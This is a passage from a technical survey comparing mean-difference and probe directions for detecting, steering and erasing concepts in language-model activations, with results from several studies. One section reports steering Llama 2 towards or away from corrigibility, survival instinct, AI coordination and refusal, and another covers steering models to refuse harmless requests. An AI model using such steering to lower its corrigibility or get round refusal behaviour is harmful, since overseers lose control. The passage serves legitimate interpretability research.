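With $z=M^{1/2}v$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$r\cdot v=(M^{-1/2}r)\cdot z\;\le\;\sqrt{c}\,\sqrt{r^\top M^{-1}r},$$

and equality holds when

$$v\propto M^{-1}r .$$

Finding the best push is mathematically the same problem as finding the best classifier, with the readout $r$ replacing the mean difference $\delta$ and the penalty on side effects $M$ replacing the within-class covariance $\Sigma$. The mean difference is the best push exactly when $r$ is a positive multiple of $M\delta$, and the discriminant is best when $r$ is a positive multiple of $M\Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

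Suppose the later layers respond to the discriminant score, as would be sensible if the model has learned to cancel nuisance variation. Then $r=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. If we measure side effects by the squared length of the push, $M$ is the identity and the best push is the discriminant direction. If we measure them by $v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$, the best push is $\Sigma\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\delta$, the mean difference. So even a model whose later layers use the discriminant direction to detect a concept may be easier to steer along the mean difference, depending on how we measure side effects.

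Each percentage in the table for the film-review example is the effect of a push as a share of the largest effect any push could have under the same constraint.

| The outcome depends on | Cost of the push | Best push | Mean difference | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | Squared length | $(1,0)$ | 100% | 75% |
| Discriminant score | Squared length | $(2.25,-2)$ | 75% | 100% |
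| Discriminant score | Inverse within-class covariance | $(1,0)$ | 100% | 98% |
| First coordinate only | Inverse within-class covariance | $(2.25,2)$ | 46% | 25% |

In the last row, neither direction is close to the best push, which raises length along with sentiment. This is because the inverse covariance penalises a push less where activations already vary a lot, and reviews vary a lot in length. The penalty is partly justified because, for Gaussian activations, $\tfrac12v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted and the original distribution, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is large when steering produces activations that the later layers would seldom receive from ordinary text. Keeping the review's apparent length the same would require a different $M$ that heavily penalises changes in the second coordinate.

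Sadeghi and Becker measure a push's side effects by how much it changes the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences, again as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Neither of the previous two measures takes the model's output into account. For small pushes, the divergence grows with the square of the strength, as $v^\top Mv$ does, but $M$ now depends on how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. There is no reason to expect it to equal the identity or $\Sigma^{-1}$.

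They also test a simple guess about the readout, that a push affects the behaviour only through its component along the mean difference ($r\propto\delta$). Near the best-detecting direction in their family, the cosine with the mean difference is 0.25 to 0.46, and for the same side effect the push can be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. Under this guess, it should therefore have 33 to 63 per cent of the mean difference's effect. Across the whole family, the predicted and measured curves have correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, however, directions between the two ends steer better than predicted, so the readout there must have a component outside the mean difference.

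## Steering with the mean difference and with probe weights

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used a probe and a mean difference for different purposes in the same method. They wanted LLaMA-7B to answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you walk under a ladder. They steered attention heads, the parallel units in a layer that gather information from earlier tokens, instead of the residual stream. Each head produces a short vector, which the layer transforms and adds to the residual stream.

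### Inference-time intervention

For every head, Li and colleagues trained a logistic probe to tell true answers from false ones, using the head's output at the last token of the answer. Many of the probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3 per cent accuracy on validation data. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote its answer, they moved the output $x$ of each chosen head by

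$$x' = x+\alpha\,\sigma\,\hat v ,$$

where $\hat v$ is a direction of length 1, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

Li and colleagues thus used the probes to choose where to steer. They tried both the probe's weights and the mean difference as $\hat v$, searching for the best strength separately for each. Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". The divergence in the last column measures how much steering changes next-word predictions on ordinary web text.

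| Direction | Best strength | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

Steering with the mean difference raised the score by 11.8 points, and steering with the probe weights raised it by 4.3. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the probe's smaller gain, because a head's output in LLaMA-7B has only 128 numbers, and each half of the data contained almost 3,000 labelled answers. Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. They used the mean difference in their other experiments, where it raised the score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent.

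The mean difference also disturbed ordinary text more than four times as much, which makes the comparison less clear-cut. If the gain grows with the square root of the divergence, as one would expect for small pushes, the probe weights would gain about 9 points at a divergence of 0.27, and most of the mean difference's lead would disappear. However, the search could have selected a stronger push along the probe weights and didn't, presumably because the score had stopped rising. The mean difference's score also had a standard deviation of about 5 points over five runs. The result therefore favours the mean difference when each direction is used at its own best strength, but it doesn't show which is better when side effects are equal.

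### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark ran a stricter test by steering LLaMA-2 on a kind of statement they had not used to find the directions. They found the directions using statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", then applied them to statements about the meaning of Spanish words. The prompt gave two translations, one labelled TRUE and one FALSE, then a third for the model to label.

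To choose where to intervene, they first swapped activations between pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "Chicago" and "Toronto" in a statement about a city in Canada. Swaps at the statement's last word and the punctuation after it had a large effect on the label over a range of early and middle layers. They steered at these positions and layers, adding the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracting it from those of true ones.

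Let $D$ be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over the test statements. With $D_{\text{true}}$ and $D_{\text{false}}$ for the unsteered model and $D'_{\text{false}}$ for false statements after steering, the *normalised indirect effect* is

$$\text{NIE}=\frac{D'_{\text{false}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}} .$$

It is 0 if steering has no effect and 1 if steering makes the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The formula for steering the model to label true statements FALSE swaps the two classes.

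| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Probe | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Probe | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
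| | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Probe | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Probe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference steered better than the probe in every comparison, usually by a wide margin, even though both kinds of direction classified the Spanish statements with very similar accuracy. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. With directions from the city statements, the probe even scored higher at making the model treat true statements as false, by 0.99 to 0.89. But seven of the eight directions trained on truth labels scored between 0.95 and 1.03 on that task. At scores near 1, the model already treats true statements as false about as confidently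 as it does real falsehoods, so a better direction can improve the result very little. There was more room for improvement in making the model treat false statements as true, and on that task the mean difference scored higher with all four truth-labelled training sets, by 0.03 to 0.20.

How Marks and Tegmark set the strength explains part of the gap. They didn't tune it. They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own score, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For a probe with weights $w$ and a mean difference $\delta$, this requires a push $\theta$ along $w$ with $w\cdot\theta=w\cdot\delta$, and so

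$$\theta=\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\|w\|^2}\,w,\qquad \|\theta\|=\|\delta\|\cos\varphi ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $w$ and $\delta$. The mean difference is added at its full length, while a probe at 60 degrees to it gets a push half as long. If the model responds only to the component along $\delta$, that probe has a quarter of the mean difference's effect, whereas with a push of equal length it would have half. In the 13B model, the probe trained on cities had 17 to 21 per cent of the mean difference's effect. An angle of 63 to 66 degrees would be enough to produce this, and at equal lengths the figure would be 41 to 46 per cent. The probe would still lose, but by a factor of a little over two instead of five or six. (This calculation assumes that the response is linear, which is only roughly true of probabilities.)

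The scaling may also explain a result that surprised Marks and Tegmark. In the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" statements made the directions more accurate at classifying the Spanish statements but much worse at steering. The mean difference's steering effect fell from 0.71 to 0.26 in one case and from 0.79 to 0.53 in the other. In that model, true and false statements of the two kinds separate along opposite directions, so pooling the data largely cancels the two mean differences and leaves a shorter steering vector. In the 70B model, they separate along a common direction, and the drop did not occur.

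The directions in the last two rows of the table come from text that is neither true nor false. Marks and Tegmark had a smaller LLaMA model generate passages and end each one with either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. Steering the 13B model with the mean difference between these two groups has effects of 0.70 and 0.54, not far below those of most directions from true and false statements. But probes trained on this text classify truth worse than chance on some data sets. They fail where truth and probability do not match, as in "The city of Paris is not in France", a false statement that ends in a very probable word.

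Marks and Tegmark suggest that the choice of test statements is responsible. For the Spanish translations, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the 70B model gives it is 0.95. Steering towards "this text is likely" could therefore make the model answer TRUE without changing any representation of truth. Steering on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would separate the two explanations, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open. Either way, a large indirect effect shows that a direction influences the answer on the statements tested, but the name of the data set it came from is weak evidence of what the direction represents.

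### Seven behaviours in Llama 2

Both studies concern truthfulness. Im and Li extended the comparison to seven behaviours, including refusal, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and wealth-seeking. They steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat at layer 13 on questions with two possible answers and measured the average probability of the answer that shows the desired behaviour.

| Behaviour | Towards it: mean difference | Towards it: classifier | Away from it: mean difference | Away from it: classifier |
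|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 69% | 42% | 14% | 21% |
| Corrigibility | 86% | 79% | 24% | 37% |
| One-boxing | 65% | 54% | 32% | 37% |
| Refusal | 88% | 79% | 23% | 49% |
| Self-awareness | 65% | 40% | 14% | 18% |
| Survival instinct | 62% | 43% | 22% | 34% |
| Wealth-seeking | 64% | 56% | 28% | 36% |

One-boxing is a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has already predicted the agent's decision. A lower figure is better when the aim is to steer away from a behaviour, so the mean difference performed best in all 14 comparisons. Im and Li regard this as confirming their theorem that the mean difference is the best constant shift.

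But the two vectors differed in length as well as direction. Im and Li left the mean difference at its natural length and, following Li and colleagues, scaled the classifier's vector to one standard deviation of the activations along its direction. They then used validation data to choose a multiplier for each vector from six values between 0.5 and 3. They report that the two directions were similar on corrigibility, but that the classifier's vector improved the results less because it was much shorter.

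If two equally large classes have averages a distance $g$ apart along some direction, the standard deviation of all the activations along it is at least $g/2$, and close to $g/2$ when the classes barely overlap. In that case the classifier's vector, whose length is this standard deviation, is about half as long as the gap along its direction, which is itself no longer than the mean difference. With a multiplier of 3, the classifier can therefore push at most about 1.5 times the length of the mean difference, while the mean difference can push up to 3 times its own length. Li and colleagues, who measured strength in the same units, chose a multiplier of 15 for probe weights. They steered individual heads, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it suggests that a limit of 3 is low. Without a comparison at equal lengths or equal side effects, the multiple-choice results can't show whether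 a direction is worse or the push along it was too short.

Two further experiments add to the doubt. In the first, Im and Li considered only questions where the unsteered model already preferred the desired answer. Steering with the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier's vector raised it by 1 to 12. Steering strongly enough to correct the wrong answers apparently overshoots on many of the questions the model already got right. The mean difference led overall because of large gains on the other questions.

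In the second test, Im and Li had the model write free-form answers with steering multipliers of 1 and −1, and compared GPT-4's ratings of how strongly the answers showed the behaviour. The mean difference changed the rating more for four behaviours and the classifier for three, but the classifier's margins were larger. On corrigibility, the classifier changed the rating by 7.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.3 for the mean difference. The average change over the seven behaviours was 1.65 points for the classifier and 1.09 for the mean difference, although corrigibility accounts for most of the classifier's total. So the vector with the smallest average error doesn't always have the largest effect on what the model writes.

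### A family of directions at equal side effects

To avoid the problem of unequal strengths, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at strengths that produced the same amount of side effect. They also tested the directions in between, using the regularised discriminant $w_\lambda$ at 13 values of $\lambda$ from $0.001\tau$ (a strong correction for covariance) to $1000\tau$ (almost exactly the mean difference), as well as the mean difference itself. Here $\tau$ is the average within-class variance per dimension.

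The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, each steered at one layer a little before the middle. The truthfulness test used TruthfulQA and measured how much steering widened the log-likelihood margin between the true answer and the best false one. The sentiment test gave each model the first 24 words of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the log-odds of eight favourable words, such as "great", over eight unfavourable ones, such as "terrible". None of the test questions or reviews were used to estimate the directions.

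Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at equal side effects, using the mean difference to set the level. They pushed along the mean difference by 10 per cent of the activation's length (1 per cent in Gemma, whose activations are far longer) and measured how much the next-word predictions changed on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. The divergence was very small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. They then pushed along each of the other directions at the strength that produced the same divergence, which they estimated by interpolating between six measured strengths.

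Detection worked best near $\lambda=\tau$ in all six combinations of model and concept. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. The table gives steering effects as percentages of the mean difference's effect at the same budget. For the "selected" direction, the best $\lambda$ was chosen on one half of the held-out data and the direction's effect was measured on the other half.

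| Concept | Model | $\lambda=\tau$ | $\lambda=\tau$, matched texts | Selected | Selected, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% | 101% | 104% |
| | Qwen | 25% | 19% | 110% | 108% |
| | Gemma | 64% | 130% | 107% | 187% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% | 131% | 103% |
| | Qwen | 79% | 34% | 156% | 131% |
| | Gemma | 100% | 54% | 127% | 99% |

For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect, and no direction was clearly better than the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker had decided beforehand that an improvement had to reach 10 per cent to count, so Qwen's improvement of 9.6 per cent did not count.

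The sentiment results depended on the texts used to estimate the directions. When these were the first 120 words of each review, the best detector, at $\tau$ or $3\tau$ depending on the model, steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56 per cent better. Steering, however, took place at the end of a much shorter prompt. When Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the intermediate direction's gain vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31 per cent in Qwen. The direction at $\lambda=\tau$ fell to 22–54 per cent of the mean difference's effect, much as it had for truthfulness. The new estimates matched the steering prompts but also used less of each review, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes mattered.

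Truthfulness showed the opposite pattern. Matching the texts meant dropping an instruction telling the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. In Gemma, this reduced the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, and even the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ then steered better than the mean difference. The 187 per cent in the table therefore reflects a weak mean difference more than a strong alternative.

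Sadeghi and Becker tested ten depths to see whether the result depended on the layer. For each layer, model and concept, they found the directions within one standard error of the best for detection, and did the same for steering. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the steering set lay further towards the mean difference than the detection set, and in 55 of those the two sets did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all.

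The mean difference itself did not win in all 59 cases. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat it by 23 to 97 per cent at every layer where the mean difference had a positive effect, although the sweep used the unmatched texts. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction won at some layers, such as 16 and 18 in Llama, but not at those where the mean difference was strongest. Varying the side-effect budget from a quarter to four times its original size barely changed the overall pattern. The best steering direction always had $\lambda$ of at least $3\tau$, but it was the mean difference itself only once.

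### Why the curves have this shape

Much of this follows if a push affects the behaviour only through its component along the mean difference. With $a_\lambda$ for the strength at which direction $w_\lambda$ uses up the side-effect budget, and $a_\delta$ for the same strength along the mean difference, the effects should then be in the ratio

$$\frac{S(\lambda)}{S(\delta)}\approx\frac{a_\lambda}{a_\delta}\,\cos(w_\lambda,\delta) .$$

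For truthfulness in Qwen, the formula predicts 33, 79 and 111 per cent of the mean difference's effect at $\lambda=\tau$, $10\tau$ and $100\tau$, and Sadeghi and Becker measured 25, 80 and 112 per cent. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the predicted excess over 100 per cent must come from a longer push. A slight correction for covariance evidently removes a part of the mean difference that disturbs neutral text but adds little to truthfulness.

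The formula is less accurate elsewhere. At $100\tau$ it predicts 112 per cent for sentiment in Llama and 119 in Qwen, but the measured values are 129 and 151. For truthfulness in Gemma it predicts 33, 53 and 58 per cent, but the measured values are 64, 107 and 103. Gemma's mean difference has a component that contributes to neither detection nor steering, and this lowers every cosine between the mean difference and another direction. The component also makes the mean difference a poor detector, with an AUROC of about 0.6 for both concepts, though steering along the mean difference still works.

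Sadeghi and Becker also replaced addition with rotation, which turns the activation towards the chosen direction and keeps its length. A gate reduces the angle when the activation already points that way. In the four combinations where rotation could reach the side-effect budget, the best steering directions lay between $3\tau$ and $32\tau$, again closer to the mean difference than the best detectors. An intermediate direction beat the mean difference on truthfulness by 73 per cent in Llama and 40 per cent in Qwen. These gains are hard to interpret because, for intermediate directions in those two models, the gate opened much wider on the task than on neutral sentences. This allowed a larger intervention for the same measured side effect. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, the gate stayed mostly shut, so no comparison was possible.

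The two ends of the family differ less clearly on a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for "unknown" from 4,000 factual questions by comparing the questions for which none of a model's six answers was correct with the rest. Steering towards "unknown" should make the model reply "I don't know" more often. On wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, the mean difference raised the share of such replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The direction chosen for detection raised it by 32, 28 and 18, and was clearly weaker only in Llama. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1.

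These experiments are the best evidence so far that the mean difference's advantage over detection-optimised directions is not due only to push length, but they have limits. The directions come from a formula, and a logistic probe fitted to a few thousand examples, with even more dimensions than that, may point in a different direction. The budget covers only the next word after neutral sentences, so two directions that use it up equally may still damage a long answer by different amounts. A wider margin between a true and a false answer does not necessarily change which one the model gives.

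### Probe accuracy as a guide to where to steer

In inference-time intervention, the mean difference was a better steering direction than the probe weights, but probes were still used to choose which attention heads to steer. Li and colleagues had some evidence that this choice matters. Steering every head with the mean difference gave a best score of 35.4 per cent on TruthfulQA, compared with 42.3 per cent for the 48 selected heads. They also trained one probe on the outputs of all heads together and steered the coordinates with the largest weights. This made 55.3 per cent of answers truthful, but many were uninformative, so the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness was only 39.2 per cent. The divergence on ordinary text also rose to 1.95.

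Accuracy is a doubtful criterion for this purpose, since a head may carry information about a concept that nothing downstream uses. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, rank heads by their effect on the output instead. They start from two prompts that differ in the concept, for example a request to explain time in prose and the same request in verse, and collect the model's response to each. They then run the prose prompt again but replace one head's output $z$ with the value $z_v$ it had on the verse prompt. The head's score is

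$$\text{IE}=\log P(r_{\text{verse}}\mid \text{prose prompt},\,z\leftarrow z_v)-\log P(r_{\text{prose}}\mid \text{prose prompt},\,z\leftarrow z_v),$$

where $r_{\text{verse}}$ and $r_{\text{prose}}$ are the two complete responses. A head scores highly if its output alone makes the verse response more likely relative to the prose one. Testing every head this way is expensive, so they also use a linear approximation that scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

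Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared these rankings with probe accuracy and random choice on three tasks: making a model refuse harmless requests, making it more critical of poems the user likes, and making it answer in verse. They used Qwen1.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and SOLAR 10.7B, with 50 pairs of prompts per task. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the top mark for the concept, for relevance and for fluency. They averaged the success rate over 120 settings, combining ten steering strengths with twelve proportions of heads, from 1 to 100 per cent.

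Averaged over three ways of steering, the success rate was 0.40 for both causal rankings, 0.34 for probe accuracy and 0.27 for random heads. The gap was larger for mean-difference steering alone, where the averages over nine combinations of model and task were 0.51 for either causal ranking, 0.37 for probe accuracy and 0.32 for random heads. Probes were therefore only slightly better than random choice. In 94 per cent of the comparisons with mean-difference steering, at least one causal method was significantly better than the baseline. That is a generous standard, because any of three causal methods could meet it. The third method, which scores a head by switching it off, did worse than probes on average.

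Selecting heads with probes sometimes worked better. When steering with the mean difference, it scored slightly higher on refusal in OLMo (0.58 against 0.55). It scored much higher on verse in Qwen (0.45 against 0.20) when Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average on the verse prompts instead of adding a difference. Averaging over a grid also favours methods that work across many settings, whereas a practitioner would tune the strength and the number of heads and use only the best combination.

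Most of these success rates were measured on the same prompts used to compute the steering vectors and rank the heads. On new data sets, success with the best causal ranking fell to 10–30 per cent for criticism, 40–80 per cent for refusal and 20–80 per cent for verse. Selecting heads may not be necessary either. Steering a random 3 per cent of them made the model critical every time on the original prompts, and for some models and tasks, steering every head worked as well as steering a selected few.

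## Removing a concept by projecting out a direction

Ablating a direction tests whether a behaviour depends on it, whereas steering along the direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. A researcher finds the direction using one set of texts, then runs the model on new texts and removes the activations' component along that direction at chosen layers and tokens. If this eliminates the behaviour and ablating a random direction does not, the behaviour depended on something along the tested direction.

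Ablation tests more strictly than steering whether the model needs a direction. If the later layers respond only to the component along the mean difference $\delta$, steering along a direction 60 degrees away from $\delta$ has the same effect as steering along $\delta$ when the push is twice as strong. Ablation has no strength to increase, so projecting out that direction removes only $\cos^2 60°$, or 25 per cent, of the gap between the classes along $\delta$. A direction that only correlates with the one the model uses can therefore steer well without being necessary.

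Refusal is the best-known case of a mean difference that proved causally important. According to *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that models' refusals depend on a single direction, the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

### When no linear classifier can find the concept

*LEACE* (2023) shows that a concept is hidden from linear classifiers exactly when the two classes have the same mean activation. "Hidden" means that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the classifier's score, such as the logistic loss.

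If the classes share the mean $\mu$, a linear classifier with score $w\cdot h+b$ does no better than one that always gives the score $w\cdot\mu+b$. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that class's average score, which is $w\cdot\mu+b$ for both classes.

Conversely, if the mean difference $\delta$ is not zero, a logistic probe can beat the best constant guess. When the probe starts at $w=0$ with its offset set to that guess, its first training step moves $w$ along $\delta$, and a small enough step lowers the loss.

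*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have an AUROC above 0.5 even when the class means are equal. Suppose three positive texts score 1 and one scores −3, while three negative texts score −1 and one scores 3. Both means are zero, so logistic regression gives the score no weight. Yet a threshold at zero classifies 75 per cent of the texts correctly, and the AUROC is 0.56.

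The condition also does not prevent nonlinear classifiers from detecting the concept, and a model's later layers are nonlinear. The research group EleutherAI describes an edit that uses each text's true label to move both classes to a common mean. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited activations often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original activations.

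### Projecting out the mean difference or the probe weights

If an edit multiplies every activation by a matrix $P$ and perhaps adds a constant, the difference between the class means becomes $P\delta$. The edit hides a two-class concept from linear classifiers exactly when $P\delta=0$. For the removal of a single direction $v$, with $\hat v$ for $v$ scaled to length 1,

$$P\delta=\delta-(\hat v\cdot\delta)\,\hat v ,$$

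which is zero only if $v$ is parallel to $\delta$. Removing any other direction, at an angle $\varphi$ to the mean difference, leaves the class means $\|\delta\|\sin\varphi$ apart. At the angles of 63 to 76 degrees that Sadeghi and Becker measured between the mean difference and a regularised discriminant, 89 to 97 per cent of the distance would remain.

Consider film reviews whose activations contain sentiment twice. The first coordinate is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.01. The second is 3 or −3, plus independent noise with variance 1. Then

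$$\delta=\begin{pmatrix}2\\6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta=\begin{pmatrix}200\\6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The best classifier relies almost entirely on the less noisy first coordinate, so its direction is about 70 degrees from the mean difference. Removing the classifier's direction leaves the second coordinate almost intact, with class means 5.94 apart and a standard deviation of 1, and a newly fitted classifier is still 99.9 per cent accurate. If the later layers read sentiment from the second coordinate, the model's outputs barely change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it doesn't use sentiment. Removing the mean difference leaves only the direction $(3,-1)$, along which the two classes have identical distributions.

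*Null It Out* (2020) targets the leftover information with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a classifier, removes its direction, and repeats this on what remains until classification fails. Each round may also remove information unrelated to the concept. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) hid gender in word vectors with one mean-difference projection, while INLP needed 10 to 15. INLP removes a maximum-margin direction, which they point out does not necessarily bring most of the two classes together. However, a few extreme texts can distort the mean difference.

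The extra projections matter when researchers want to find out what information a model needs. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, 2025) removed grammatical information from BERT, an earlier language model, and measured how well it still predicted words. The table gives their results for 41 kinds of grammatical relation. Accuracy was 94.1 per cent when nothing was removed.

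| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions | After adding the true labels back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| Mean differences | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |

Removing grammatical information with INLP caused a collapse, but removing 779 random directions caused an even worse one, so the collapse can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. With the other two methods, removing grammatical information was clearly more harmful than removing random directions.

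LEACE, the method named after its paper, makes the smallest edit on average that equalises the class means. For two classes and an invertible covariance matrix, its formula reduces to

$$h'=h-\frac{w_{\text{disc}}\cdot(h-\mu)}{w_{\text{disc}}\cdot\delta}\;\delta ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all activations. It measures how much of the concept is present with the discriminant, then subtracts that amount along the mean difference. In the earlier film-review example, where length raised both coordinates, projecting out the mean difference sets the first coordinate to zero and so also deletes what it contained about length. LEACE replaces it with 8/9 of the second coordinate, a reasonable estimate of the effect of length. The average squared change to the activation is 1.47 instead of 3.25.

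*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing one probe direction from a running network can be misleading. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones. After he removed a probe's direction, a new probe matched the original's accuracy in every case he checked. On the odd-or-even task and a related one, the removal reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9 per cent. When he used INLP instead, nine of the ten combinations of task and network lost 78 to 98 per cent of their above-chance accuracy, while random removals of the same size caused losses of at most 4 per cent.

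Jiang also notes that converting a probe fitted to standardised activations back to the original units gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary. The activations may then have such a small component along the probe's direction that removing it changes almost nothing. He did not test the mean difference. By the LEACE theorem, a single projection would have hidden the odd-or-even label from linear probes, but it might not have done the same damage to the networks, which are nonlinear.

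### The worst-case argument

EleutherAI gives an argument for steering or ablating along the mean difference when we don't know which direction the model uses. The labels may contain errors, or the model may use a related concept, such as what people commonly believe instead of what is true. The argument assumes that the model's version of the concept is a linear score $\beta\cdot h+\alpha$, and that this score predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant does, under a convex loss that falls as the score moves towards the correct label.

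Under these assumptions, $\beta\cdot\delta$ must be positive. If it were zero or negative, the positive texts would score no higher on average than the negative ones, and by Jensen's inequality the score could not do better than a constant. Conversely, any $\beta$ with $\beta\cdot\delta>0$ does better than a constant once it is suitably scaled and the offset is adjusted.

Adding a vector $u$ changes the model's score by $\beta\cdot u$. If $u$ points along the mean difference $\delta$, this change is positive for every score that meets the assumptions. For any other direction, some permitted $\beta$ has $\beta\cdot u<0$, so adding $u$ would move the model's concept the wrong way. Among vectors of equal length, the one along $\delta$ therefore has the best worst-case effect on the score.

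The "worst-case optimal" guarantee covers only the sign of the change, not its size, because $\beta\cdot\delta$ can be arbitrarily close to zero. It also applies only to adding a vector. The corresponding guarantee for projecting one out is the LEACE theorem. Once $\delta$ is removed, every linear score has the same average in both classes, whatever $\beta$ is.

The assumptions can also fail. Galeone and colleagues asked a small Gemma 2 model about real and invented places and people, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The mean difference separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. Refusal therefore did not depend on a linear score in the later layers that rose along this direction. Removing another, hand-picked detection direction left the model's next-word prediction unchanged, but this is weak evidence about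 refusal because the prediction was only the first part of the invented name.

### Classification, steering and removal on one concept

A 2023 forum post, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, tested directions for all three purposes. The data set contains pairs of scenarios in which one is more pleasant than the other, such as forgetting a mask on a visit to a nursing home or to a pet shop. The researchers used half of the roughly 13,700 training examples to find directions in Llama 2 Chat 7B. To test removal, they projected out each direction and trained a new classifier on the other half.

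Logistic regression classified best, with about 83 per cent accuracy, but steered clearly worse than most other directions in the later layers. Removing its direction left as much information about pleasantness as removing nothing. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" classified 78 per cent of the pairs correctly and could steer the model, but removing it had no visible effect either. Removing the mean difference worked about as well as LEACE. In both cases, a classifier trained after the removal still did better than chance, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent only when it was trained on the same examples used for the removal.

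*Representation Engineering* (2023) reports a similar pattern for Llama 2 Chat 13B. Logistic regression gave the highest accuracy, but its direction hardly changed the model's behaviour and, in the paper's words, "only identifies neural correlates". The mean difference did best overall. One of the researchers behind the forum post later wrote in a forum comment that directions found by linear probes can't be steered or ablated, and that the post's results had appeared in this paper. The post, the paper and the comment therefore count as one line of evidence.

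The comment also overstates its point about steering, since probe directions did steer models in experiments by Li and colleagues and by Marks and Tegmark. The removal tests measured whether a classifier could still find the concept, not whether the model's text changed. The LEACE theorem already guarantees that the mean difference succeeds on the examples used to compute it, so the experiment's new finding is that most of the effect carries over to new examples.

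A separate forum post by Fabien, of the auditing organisation SaferAI, comes closer to testing what the model uses. In GPT-J, he swapped the activations' components along a candidate direction between paired sentences, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", and checked whether the predictions changed accordingly. For probe directions, the predictions mostly did not. In a later note, he adds that ablating the mean difference still worked reasonably well on automatically generated data, but ablating gender did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks.

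### Refusal and sycophancy

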